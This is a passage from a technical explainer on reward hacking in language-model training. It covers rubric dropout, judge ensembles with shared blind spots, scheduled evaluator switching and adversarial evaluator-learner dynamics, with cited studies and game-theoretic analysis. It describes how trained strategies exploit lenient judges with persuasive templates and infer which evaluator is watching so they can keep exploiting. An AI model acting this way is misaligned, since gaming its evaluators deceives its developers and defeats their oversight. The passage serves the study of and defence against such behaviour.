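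The division by the group's spread may also matter, and they note that their formula describes the advantage before this step. Suppose two criteria have weights 4 and 1, and half the responses satisfy each, independently. Under the full rubric, the first criterion affects the advantage four times as much as the second. If each mask keeps only one of the two, the division gives them equal influence on average. Dropout could therefore reduce the influence of a heavily weighted criterion that the strategy has learned to game.

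Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The proxy judge was gpt-4o-mini and the stronger "gold" judge was claude-sonnet-4-6. Both judges also scored the models on questions from outside the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on science, the results on those questions were:

| Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Fall from peak by step 600 | Criteria that only the proxy judge accepted, steps 400–600 |
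|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 points | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 points | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 points | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late gold score by 7 points, but the score still fell far below its peak. The full-rubric reward on training prompts stayed between 94.8% and 96.3% in all three runs, so it gave almost no indication of the decline. Without dropout, late responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

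In medicine, the gain at the same model size was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1. Dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria helped at least slightly, but dropping 60% left the score half a point below the run without dropout. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to subsets too small to cover every aspect of quality.

Nearly every configuration was run only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which was trained twice and had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2. The 3-point difference between identical configurations is larger than most of the gains in medicine, so those gains could be due to chance. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

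The flaws of the proxy judge explain why the decline continued. At step 600 of the science run without dropout, it accepted 89.5% of all criteria, while the gold judge accepted only 46%. In nearly every disagreement, the proxy judge accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected. With dropout, the same lenient judge still marks the remaining criteria, so a style that gets higher marks from this judge in general works like exploit C. A shortcut also loses nothing when its criterion is dropped, because it just earns nothing from that criterion on that step, whereas a caught exploit in the running example loses 1.

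### Overlapping criteria

Dropping a criterion does little if another one rewards the same thing. A medical rubric in the study, for a question about the ages at which children get an elbow injury, has three criteria for stating or explaining that the injury becomes rare after about age 5. If each drops out independently with probability 0.5, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time.

Yang and colleagues address this with block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. In logged results, dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward. The researchers estimate that dropping blocks removes about 30%.

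At the same dropout rate, block dropout scored higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is the least reliable. It comes from the medical model that was trained twice, and it compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored lower than independent dropout, at 25.1 versus 26.2.

Like independent dropout, the method leaves each criterion's average influence roughly unchanged before the division by the group's spread. It makes the noise larger for shortcuts that satisfy several similar criteria at once.

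### Flaws that the whole pool shares

Averaging several evaluators' scores for each response gives the same expected score as drawing one evaluator at random, but with less noise. Experiments with plain averaging therefore show the best that a random pool could do.

Early work on reward models was encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. All three almost always beat a single reward model. When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the lowest score and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, even the lowest score and the penalised mean needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation completely.

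Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, so that they could compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. On a summarisation task, picking the best of many responses with a single reward model beat the starting strategy 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and those whose members differed from pretraining onwards raised it to 90%. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was generally worse than combining them in other ways.

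Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded. Assistant models trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. They suggest that all the reward models make the same mistake on responses unlike any in the preference data.

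Evaluators from different developers can share exploits too. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems without using the answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer runs as the reward kept rising. Solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

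They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed models from three other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the strategy found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which should have made this harder than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give a solution a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.31. A low enough probability from one evaluator could therefore have blocked a template, but evidently none of them gave one.

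### How many independent evaluators a pool contains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges each have an error variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

As J grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches ρσ². Such a panel is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

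Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and their answers were scored against the majority votes of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A model from a new family therefore adds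 more to a pool than a new prompt for a model already in it.

Optimisation probably makes matters worse than these figures suggest, because they describe ordinary items and training searches for items on which the judges fail. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound of √(2v log K) on how far the score of a response chosen from K candidates can exceed its true quality, apart from any constant offset. If the judges' errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of their mean error. When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39, using nine judges instead of one lowers this bound by about a third, and an unlimited number would lower it by only 37%.

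In Afrin and Shihab's test on maths problems, five judges together chose correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. No method of combining their scores, including taking the minimum, clearly beat the plain mean. Differences were hard to detect because the model that generated the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that a pool is free of shared flaws. Afrin and Shihab prove this by noting that if you add any function to the true quality of each response and subtract the same function from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Telling a good response from one that fools every judge equally therefore requires a measure of quality other than the scores.

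A shared flaw can also suppress good behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Judges strict enough to teach the models to abstain tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The 750 training questions included twelve about such capitals that the models already knew. A majority vote of five judges rejected the correct answers to ten or eleven of these, and the two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before training.

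Random errors did far less damage than systematic ones. At a more lenient threshold, the larger model refused 38% and 42% of these capitals under two of the individual judges, but only 4% to 5% under equally strict random rejections. Redrawing the judge from a pool wouldn't have fixed the problem if most of the judges rejected the same correct answers, because an answer that fewer than half of them accept earns less on average than "I don't know".

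### When honest work wins on average

Suppose an exploit scores g when the evaluator misses it and −c when the evaluator catches it, while honest work scores h. Let d be the combined probability of drawing an evaluator that catches the exploit. Honest work scores at least as well on average when

$$d \ge \frac{g-h}{g+c}$$

In the running example, this gives 0.7/2 = 0.35, the lower end of the evaluator's safe interval. A flaw that all the evaluators share has d = 0, so the penalty never applies, however large it is.

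When the evaluators have different flaws, the weights have to bring every exploit's d above the threshold at once. If each evaluator catches only one exploit, the values of d can't sum to more than 1. With no penalty for being caught, each exploit needs d = 0.7, so the pool can stop only one. A penalty of 1 lets it stop two, and a penalty of 6 lets it stop ten. These counts assume that training applies the full penalty. If training divides rewards by their spread within the group, then in groups containing one exploit and honest work, d has to be at least one half, however large the penalty is.

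A varied pool of judges might have helped in the loophole study by Lyu and colleagues, where one judge accepted the winning exploit 61% of the time, while honest attempts at hard problems succeeded 17% of the time. If four other judges always rejected that exploit, its average acceptance rate would be about 12%, and honest attempts would earn more reward, provided that all five judges recognised correct answers. If the other four accepted the exploit as often as the first, choosing among them at random would not help.

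A developer can test a known exploit on every evaluator and add up the weights of the evaluators that catch it. Catching unknown exploits requires an evaluator that can detect any kind of bad work. Rentschler and Roberts found that such an evaluator helps even when used rarely. Accuracy stayed stable in long runs when they showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of training prompts, and it degraded only slightly when they did so on 1%.

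They explain this as anchoring the evaluator's notion of correctness, but the inequality suggests that the size of the penalty may also matter. If the reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's probability, a persuasive template scores close to 0 when it succeeds. It scores −6.9 if an evaluator that has the answer gives it a probability of 0.001. If honest work usually gets a probability of 0.93, it scores −0.07, and the template does worse on average once the evaluator has the answer on about 1% of prompts. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how a rare check can be enough when it catches every wrong answer and the penalty is large.

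## Evaluators that change on their own schedule

Drawing evaluators from a fixed pool still gives training one fixed function to maximise. Scheduled change removes that function, because the behaviour that scores best depends on the training step. Learning theorists treat this as a tracking problem and study how closely a learner can follow a moving optimum. A developer worries that the learner will follow it too closely, because if the optimum is an exploit, a learner that tracks it well also exploits the evaluator well.

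### Following a target that drifts

The simplest model has a single number x that should match a target c, with loss (x − c)²/2. The target moves by v at every step, and the learner moves a fraction s of the way towards a noisy reading of it. Let e be the distance by which the learner trails the target, and let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-s)\,e_t + v - s\,\xi_t$$

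The average gap settles where e = (1 − s)e + v, which gives a lag of v/s. The variance V of the gap settles where V = (1 − s)²V + s²σ², which gives sσ²/(2 − s), or about sσ²/2 for small steps. The mean squared error is therefore about

$$\frac{v^2}{s^2} + \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

and it is smallest at s = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). With v = 0.01 and σ = 1, the best step size is about 0.074.

| Step size s | Lag | Variance from noise | Mean squared error |
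|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

The learner's position is a weighted average of past readings, which are 1/s steps old on average. Averaging over more readings cancels more noise, but older readings reflect where the target used to be. At the best step size, the average reading is about 14 steps old.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove the same split in any number of dimensions for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some quadratic. Up to constant factors, their error bound has a noise term proportional to the step size and a drift term inversely proportional to its square, so the best step size again follows a cube-root law. A similar bound in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) covers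 the error summed over a whole run and adds a term for a bad starting point.

No step size removes the error while the target keeps moving. At the best step size, the squared error scales with the two-thirds power of the drift, so making the drift ten times slower reduces the squared error only by a factor of about 4.6. Shrinking the steps towards zero, a standard way to remove noise when the target is fixed, makes the lag grow without limit. When drift is small compared with noise, Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with large steps and shrinking them only to the best constant size.

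Slow drift gives a developer little protection. Suppose a judge over-rewards answers of a certain length, and the developer shifts that length slightly at every training step. The model's answers will lag behind the favored length by a constant amount and still earn most of the excess reward.

### Regret when the target moves

Real evaluators can also jump. For that, theorists measure how much the target changes over a run of N steps and bound the learner's dynamic regret in terms of that amount. One measure is the path length, the total distance covered by the sequence of actions u that the learner competes with:

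$$P = \sum_{t=2}^{N} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|$$

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, analysed plain gradient steps of size η. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate his bound as

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le \frac{7D^2}{4\eta} + \frac{D\,P}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N G^2}{2}$$

where D is the width of the set of allowed actions and G is the largest possible gradient. Larger steps shrink the cost of following the target, in the middle term, and raise the last term, as in the drifting example. With η proportional to 1/√N, the regret is at most of order √N(1 + P).

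Zhang, Lu and Zhou show that Zinkevich's bound is far from the best possible. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than √(N(1 + P)), and they give one that achieves this order. With 10,000 steps and a path length of 100, ignoring constants, Zinkevich's bound is about 10,100, more than one unit per step, while theirs is about 1,005. The best step size depends on the path length, which the learner doesn't know in advance, so their method, Ader, runs several copies of gradient descent with doubling step sizes and shifts weight towards the copies that have done well. For 10,000 steps it needs eight copies.

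Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure the change in the losses instead of the change in the best action. Their variation budget V limits the total of the largest change in loss, over all actions, from each step to the next. They also give a simple way to keep up, which is to take an algorithm with low ordinary regret and restart it every b steps. If its ordinary regret over b steps is about √b, the dynamic regret over the run is at most about

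$$\frac{N}{b}\sqrt{b} + 2bV$$

Short batches waste time on relearning, and long ones leave the learner competing with a single fixed action while the best action changes. A batch length b near (N/V)^(2/3) balances the two effects and gives regret of order V^(1/3)N^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can beat this order for convex losses with noisy gradients. Even when V doesn't grow with N, the order of the regret rises from √N to N^(2/3), or from about 100 to about 460 over 10,000 steps. The restarting rule uses V to choose b, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that a learner can reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing V.

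All these bounds become useless when total change grows in proportion to time. If V = cN for a constant c, the regret is of order c^(1/3)N, so the average regret per step never shrinks. Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. In their lower-bound argument, an adversary picks one of two nearly identical loss functions at random at the start of each batch and replaces it before the learner can tell through the noise which one it faces. If V grows in proportion to N, the adversary can keep the batches short and the difference between the functions large enough to matter for the whole run. If V grows more slowly, the changes must become rarer or smaller, and the extra loss from adjusting to them is spread over more and more steps. The target can still keep moving forever. If it moves by 1/√t at step t, its total change grows only like √N.

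In the running example, each switch between watching A and watching B changes each exploit's score by 2, which uses 2 units of the budget. If the switches come at regular intervals, the total budget used grows in proportion to time. If the developer instead doubled the gap after each switch, the number of switches would grow only in proportion to log N, and a good learner would spend almost the whole run on the current exploit.

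These results assume convex losses, which rules out neural networks, although the expected score in the example meets this assumption as a function of the action probabilities. The impossibility result also concerns the worst sequence within the budget, and a regular schedule is far easier to follow. Zhang, Lu and Zhou describe Hall and Willett's variant of the path length, which counts only movement that a given model fails to predict and is therefore zero when the model predicts the schedule perfectly.

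### How often the evaluator has to switch

Suppose the evaluator watches A for T steps, then B for T steps, and so on. After each switch the strategy goes on using the old exploit for L steps, scoring −1 each time. It then moves to the other exploit and scores 1 for the remaining T − L steps. Its average score is

$$\frac{(T-L) - L}{T} = 1 - \frac{2L}{T}$$

Chasing exploits beats honest work, which scores 0.3, when T is more than about 2.9L. If the strategy takes 20 steps to change over, the developer must switch evaluators at least every 57 steps to make chasing exploits score less than honest work. If the developer switches every thousand steps, chasing exploits averages 0.96. If honest work scored 0.1 instead of 0.3, the developer would have to switch at least every 44 steps.

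Even when the evaluator switches fast enough that exploits score worse than honest work on long-run average, training may not produce honest work. Each gradient step responds only to the current scores, so training can still move toward exploits. Whether it does depends on how the learning strategy combines new scores with old ones.

### Learners that forget and learners that add up

Hedge, a standard no-regret method, keeps a running total of what each action would have scored and passes the totals, multiplied by a step size, through a softmax. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, explain that its continuous-time version is the replicator dynamics introduced earlier. If the evaluator watches A for the first thousand steps, B for the next thousand, and so on, the totals are:

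| Step | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 3,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The exploits' totals fluctuate within fixed limits, while the total for honest work keeps growing and permanently exceeds theirs from about step 3,077. Hedge ends on honest work however slow the switching is, if the run lasts well beyond three blocks. A run that stops after the first block still ends on B.

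This learner responds to a long schedule as it would to random draws in the same proportions, so the evaluator must still watch A between 35% and 65% of the time.

Now consider a learner that discounts old scores exponentially, with a memory of about M steps. Once it has been through many switches, the unwatched exploit's discounted total leads that of honest work by at most

$$M\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{T}{2M}\right) - 0.3\right]$$

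The lead stays below zero only when T is less than about 0.62M. If the evaluator switches at least every 62 steps, a learner with a memory of 100 steps always ranks honest work first. If it switches every thousand steps, the same learner can move to each new exploit because it forgets. It ranks the old exploit first for about 43 steps after each switch, honest work for the next 62, and the new exploit for the remaining 895.

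A KL penalty also has this effect. Under replicator dynamics, a penalty of strength β pulls the log-odds back towards their starting values, so the influence of earlier evaluators' scores fades over a timescale of 1/β.

Most research on changing environments aims to keep up with the changes, so it treats the accumulation of past gradients as a defect. Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, observe that ordinary regret minimisers tend to converge to the best fixed action and so do poorly when conditions change. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2025), in *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader*, cite a proof that when learners add up all past gradients, their dynamic regret per step may not vanish, even if the target's total movement stays constant. The sum grows so large that a reversal in the gradients barely affects it. They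 prune the sum whenever it has pushed the learner against the edge of the allowed set, which restores the best possible rate.

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the same weakness in a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs change every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and replicator dynamics slow down markedly after the first change and even more after the second, because their accumulated values still centre on the old equilibrium.

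In the running example the best fixed action is honest work, so a developer would want the learner to be slow in this way. This slowness becomes a drawback when the developer corrects a flawed evaluator. Suppose the evaluator watches only A for a thousand steps and then, after a repair, watches both exploits permanently. The accumulating learner keeps ranking B first for another 538 steps, compared with about 43 for the learner with a memory of 100 steps. Accumulation also leads the learner to an exploit if that exploit is the best fixed action over the schedule.

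Hedge adds up payoffs, but plain softmax gradient steps, the usual kind in training language models, barely change the logits of rare actions. A strategy that has settled on one action therefore takes a long time to leave it. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this in matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. As the game gets longer, Hedge's regret stays nearly constant, while the regret of softmax gradient steps grows roughly like the square root of the game's length, even with the best step size for each length. Adding a third action that always loses makes the regret of softmax gradient steps grow in proportion to the length.

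At the switch, tails has a low probability, so its logit rises slowly. The logit for heads also falls slowly, because the strategy plays heads almost all the time, which keeps the payoff for heads close to the average. L therefore grows with the time the strategy has had to settle, so a developer can't treat it as a constant of the learner. A long L makes exploitation less profitable, but it also leaves the strategy using the old exploit after the evaluator has begun to detect it. Separately, neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn after many changes.

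### Strategies that infer which evaluator they face

A strategy whose input includes its own recent scores can respond to a switch without any change in its parameters. In the running example, one such strategy is to use one exploit until it scores −1 and then use the other. It makes one mistake per switch, so L is 1 and its average score is 1 − 2/T. When the evaluator switches every three steps, that average is 0.33, which is still more than honest work earns.

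Training can settle on this rule as if the evaluator were fixed, because the strategy infers the evaluator's current state from its input, and each conditional rule has one expected score when averaged over the whole schedule. The strategy's actions keep changing with the schedule, but its parameters no longer need to change. A developer who saw the parameters stop changing could mistake a strategy that exploits the evaluator efficiently for one that had settled on honest work.

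Research on learning to learn shows how such rules arise. RL squared, introduced in *RL$^2$* (2016), trains a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as learning at two speeds. The weights change only once every K episodes in the same environment, while the hidden state adapts throughout those episodes. Training maximises the total reward over all K episodes, so it favours networks that identify their environment early and use that information in later episodes.

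Domain randomisation, a method for training robots in simulation, has the same objective as training on a pool of evaluators. The developer draws properties such as masses and damping coefficients at random and trains for the best average result over the draws (*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, 2019). *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, strategies trained this way can work in the real world without any real-world training. It also stresses the importance of memory.

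A random pool of evaluators gives less protection against a strategy that can use earlier scores if the developer draws an evaluator once and keeps it for several scored attempts. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two exploits, A or B, the evaluator watches for during the next ten attempts. The strategy can try A first, at an expected score of 0, and use the result to pick the unwatched exploit for the other nine. Its expected total is 9, compared with 3 for honest work. With only two attempts the totals are 1 and 0.6, so exploitation outscores honest work even when only one attempt remains after the first.

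Networks can also infer unannounced switches. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict sequences whose source changed at hidden points. The networks performed nearly as well as known optimal predictors and behaved as if computing the probability of each possible switch point and each possible current source. The task had no rewards, but the strategy in the running example requires the same inference.

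*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) extends this to choosing actions. It proves that a transformer with fixed weights can achieve dynamic regret close to the best possible rate by discounting outdated parts of its input and imitating the restarting methods described above. One form of the rate is √(JN), where J is the number of stretches between changes and N is the number of steps. With ten stretches in 10,000 steps, the regret is about 316, or 0.03 per step, ignoring constants. Further error terms shrink only with enough training data and a good enough approximation. The transformer learns by imitating a strong algorithm that can observe the whole environment during training, so the result shows that a network can contain such a rule, but it remains open whether training on scores alone would find it.

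There is less practical evidence than theory. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey systems that adapt through their input while their parameters stay fixed. They find that these systems typically fail by trusting outdated evidence, and complain that many evaluations test new tasks or longer inputs but not recovery from a change. They also point out that old evidence can become useful again when an earlier state of the environment returns. Alternating between two evaluators, as in the running example, helps a strategy with memory in this way.

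To defeat such a strategy, the evaluator has to be unpredictable as well as fast. Switching at every step catches a strategy that uses one exploit until it fails, but a strategy that always uses the exploit the evaluator watched last is never caught. Suppose instead that the evaluator switches with probability r at each step. The exploit it didn't watch last then scores 1 − 2r on average, and the one it did watch scores 2r − 1. Honest work matches or beats both only when r is between 0.35 and 0.65. At r = 0.5, the schedule is equivalent to a coin flip at each step.

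A strategy needs some evidence about the current evaluator to use any of these rules. In training where each prompt leads to one scored response, the input usually doesn't include earlier scores, which would be the most direct evidence. The strategy could still condition on a date in the prompt or on wording that differs between evaluators.

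## Evaluators that learn from the strategy they score

A strategy can beat an evaluator that changes on a schedule by predicting the schedule. An evaluator that learns has no schedule, because it shifts its monitoring towards whichever exploit the strategy has been using. Results on tracking a drifting optimum are then not enough to determine whether training will settle on an exploit, since the optimum moves in response to the learner.

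### One turn of the cycle

Leave honest work aside for now, so that the strategy can only choose between exploits A and B. The zero-sum game that remains is matching pennies. Let p be the probability that the strategy uses A and q the probability that the evaluator watches A, and measure both from the midpoint with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The strategy's expected payoff is then

$$(2p-1)(1-2q) = -xy$$

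The strategy therefore lowers f(x, y) = xy and the evaluator raises it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both sides split evenly. Suppose play starts away from it, with the strategy using A 90% of the time:

| Strategy uses A | Evaluator watches A | What the gradients do next |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | Catching A pays, so the evaluator moves towards A |
| 50% | 90% | B earns 0.8 and A earns −0.8, so the strategy moves to B |
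| 10% | 50% | Catching B pays, so the evaluator moves towards B |
| 50% | 10% | A earns 0.8 and B earns −0.8, so the strategy moves back to A |

After the fourth row, the cycle returns to the first. The strategy and the evaluator each always move in the direction that raises their own payoff at that moment. The strategy loses in the first and third quarters of the cycle and gains in the second and fourth, so its proxy score averages zero, even though every action it takes is an exploit.

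### Why plain gradient steps spiral outwards

With step size s, and both sides moving at the same time, one step gives

$$x' = x - s\,y, \qquad y' = y + s\,x$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+s^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + s²) at every step. The gradient is tangent to the circle around the equilibrium, so each straight step ends slightly outside that circle. At s = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps, and 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.64. If the strategy starts by using A 75% of the time against an even-handed evaluator, after 100 steps its use of A swings between roughly 9% and 91%.

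Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply them from the original position:

$$x' = x - s(y + s\,x), \qquad y' = y + s(x - s\,y)$$

Each extragradient step changes the squared distance to equilibrium by a factor of (1 − s²)² + s² = 1 − s² + s⁴, which is below 1 for any step size s under 1. At s = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance to 0.61 times its starting value. The distance shrinks because an extragradient step in this game is exactly a plain step plus a pull of strength s towards equilibrium.

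Optimistic methods have nearly the same effect but compute only one gradient per step. They use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is what the next gradient would be if it changed by the same amount again.

| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Both sides step at once | 1.64 times the start |
| The sides take turns | Within about 5% of the start |
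| Extragradient | 0.61 times |
| Optimistic, after one ordinary first step | 0.61 times |

When a developer alternates updates, changing the strategy first and then the evaluator, x² + y² − sxy stays constant, so x and y neither spiral outward nor settle.

The inward spiral also occurs in other games. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, recall that optimistic gradient steps reach equilibrium in unconstrained problems that are convex for one player and concave for the other. They prove the same for an optimistic version of Hedge when the strategies must stay within a bounded set, as probabilities do. Like the tracking bounds, these results cover action probabilities but not a neural network's parameters.

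### Play that returns but never settles

As the steps get smaller, the outward spiral of plain gradient steps approaches a circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a similar result for a large family of continuous-time learning rules, including replicator dynamics. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one in which every action has positive probability, play is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This holds even if the two sides use different members of the family.

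Their proof tracks each side's accumulated payoff differences. A ball of starting points in that space keeps its volume as play unfolds, so it can't collapse onto a single point. They also find a quantity that never changes during play. For matching pennies under replicator dynamics, it reduces to a function of the product

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

The logarithm of p(1 − p) changes at a rate of 2(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q) and that of q(1 − q) at the opposite rate, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. If play starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.0225, and q is 0.9 or 0.1 whenever p passes through 0.5. The product is 0.0625 only at the equilibrium, p = q = 0.5, so play that starts anywhere else can't reach it.

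Real training takes finite steps, which makes the behaviour worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when both sides use Hedge, play moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. They extend the argument to decreasing step sizes and to other learning rules of the same family. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, contrasts replicator dynamics, which recur in these games, with Hedge, which goes to the boundary with any constant step size. Near the boundary, the log-odds must change more before either side switches, so each switch takes longer than the last. The evaluator therefore watches A for a long stretch and then B for a longer one, which resembles the slow schedules that a forgetful strategy exploits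 easily.

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) establishes cycles and recurrence for a large class of games that are neither convex nor concave, so the added complexity of neural networks does not by itself prevent this behavior.

### What the average guarantees

The time average behaves much better, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let u(x, y) now stand for the strategy's payoff in any zero-sum game with a fixed payoff table, where x and y are the two sides' action probabilities. After T steps, suppose the strategy's regret per step is at most ε₁ and the evaluator's at most ε₂:

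$$\max_x \frac1T\sum_t u(x,y_t) - \frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t) - \min_y \frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y) \le \varepsilon_2$$

Expected payoffs are linear in each side's probabilities, so averaging the payoffs against y₁ to y_T is the same as playing once against their average ȳ. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payoffs actually earned and leaves

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) \le \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

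The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) lies between the two terms on the left, so if both sides played their averages, neither could gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by changing alone. As regret per step goes to zero, the averages approach equilibrium.

The proof does not require play itself to settle. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that plain gradient steps with a constant step size have vanishing regret per step in zero-sum games with two actions per side, and the proof relies on play diverging from equilibrium. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of fictitious play, in which each side always picks the single action that would have done best so far. The variant, called optimistic, counts the latest step twice. The paper proves that its total regret stays below a constant in two-action zero-sum games with a unique interior equilibrium.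 Its averages therefore approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, even though in matching pennies the strategy plays either A or B with certainty at every step.

With only A and B available, an average near equilibrium is worth nothing to a developer, because both are exploits. Honest work changes this. If it takes up a share h of the run, the evaluator could have held the strategy's average to at most 0.3h, by always watching the exploit that the strategy used more. Against any evaluator, honest work earns 0.3. The left side of the last inequality is therefore at least 0.3(1 − h), which gives

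$$1-h \le \frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{0.3}$$

Here the average directly measures behaviour, since 1 − h is the share of the run that the strategy spends on exploits. If both sides use Hedge with step size η, the standard regret bounds add up to at most ln 6/(ηT) + η per step. With η = 0.01, exploits take up at most about 9% of the first 10,000 steps and 4% of the first 100,000. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a stronger bound in continuous time. Starting from equal probabilities, the strategy spends at most about six units of time on exploits in total, however long the run lasts.

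This is the best case for an evaluator that learns, and it depends on conditions that language-model training may not meet. Both sides need low regret, which plain softmax gradient steps can fail to achieve once they have settled on an action. The guarantee also weakens as the payoff for honest work falls. At a payoff of 0.03, the same regret would permit ten times as much exploitation. The equilibrium is also only as good as the evaluator's options, so exploit C, which no evaluator watches for, would still win.

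### Getting the final strategy to equilibrium

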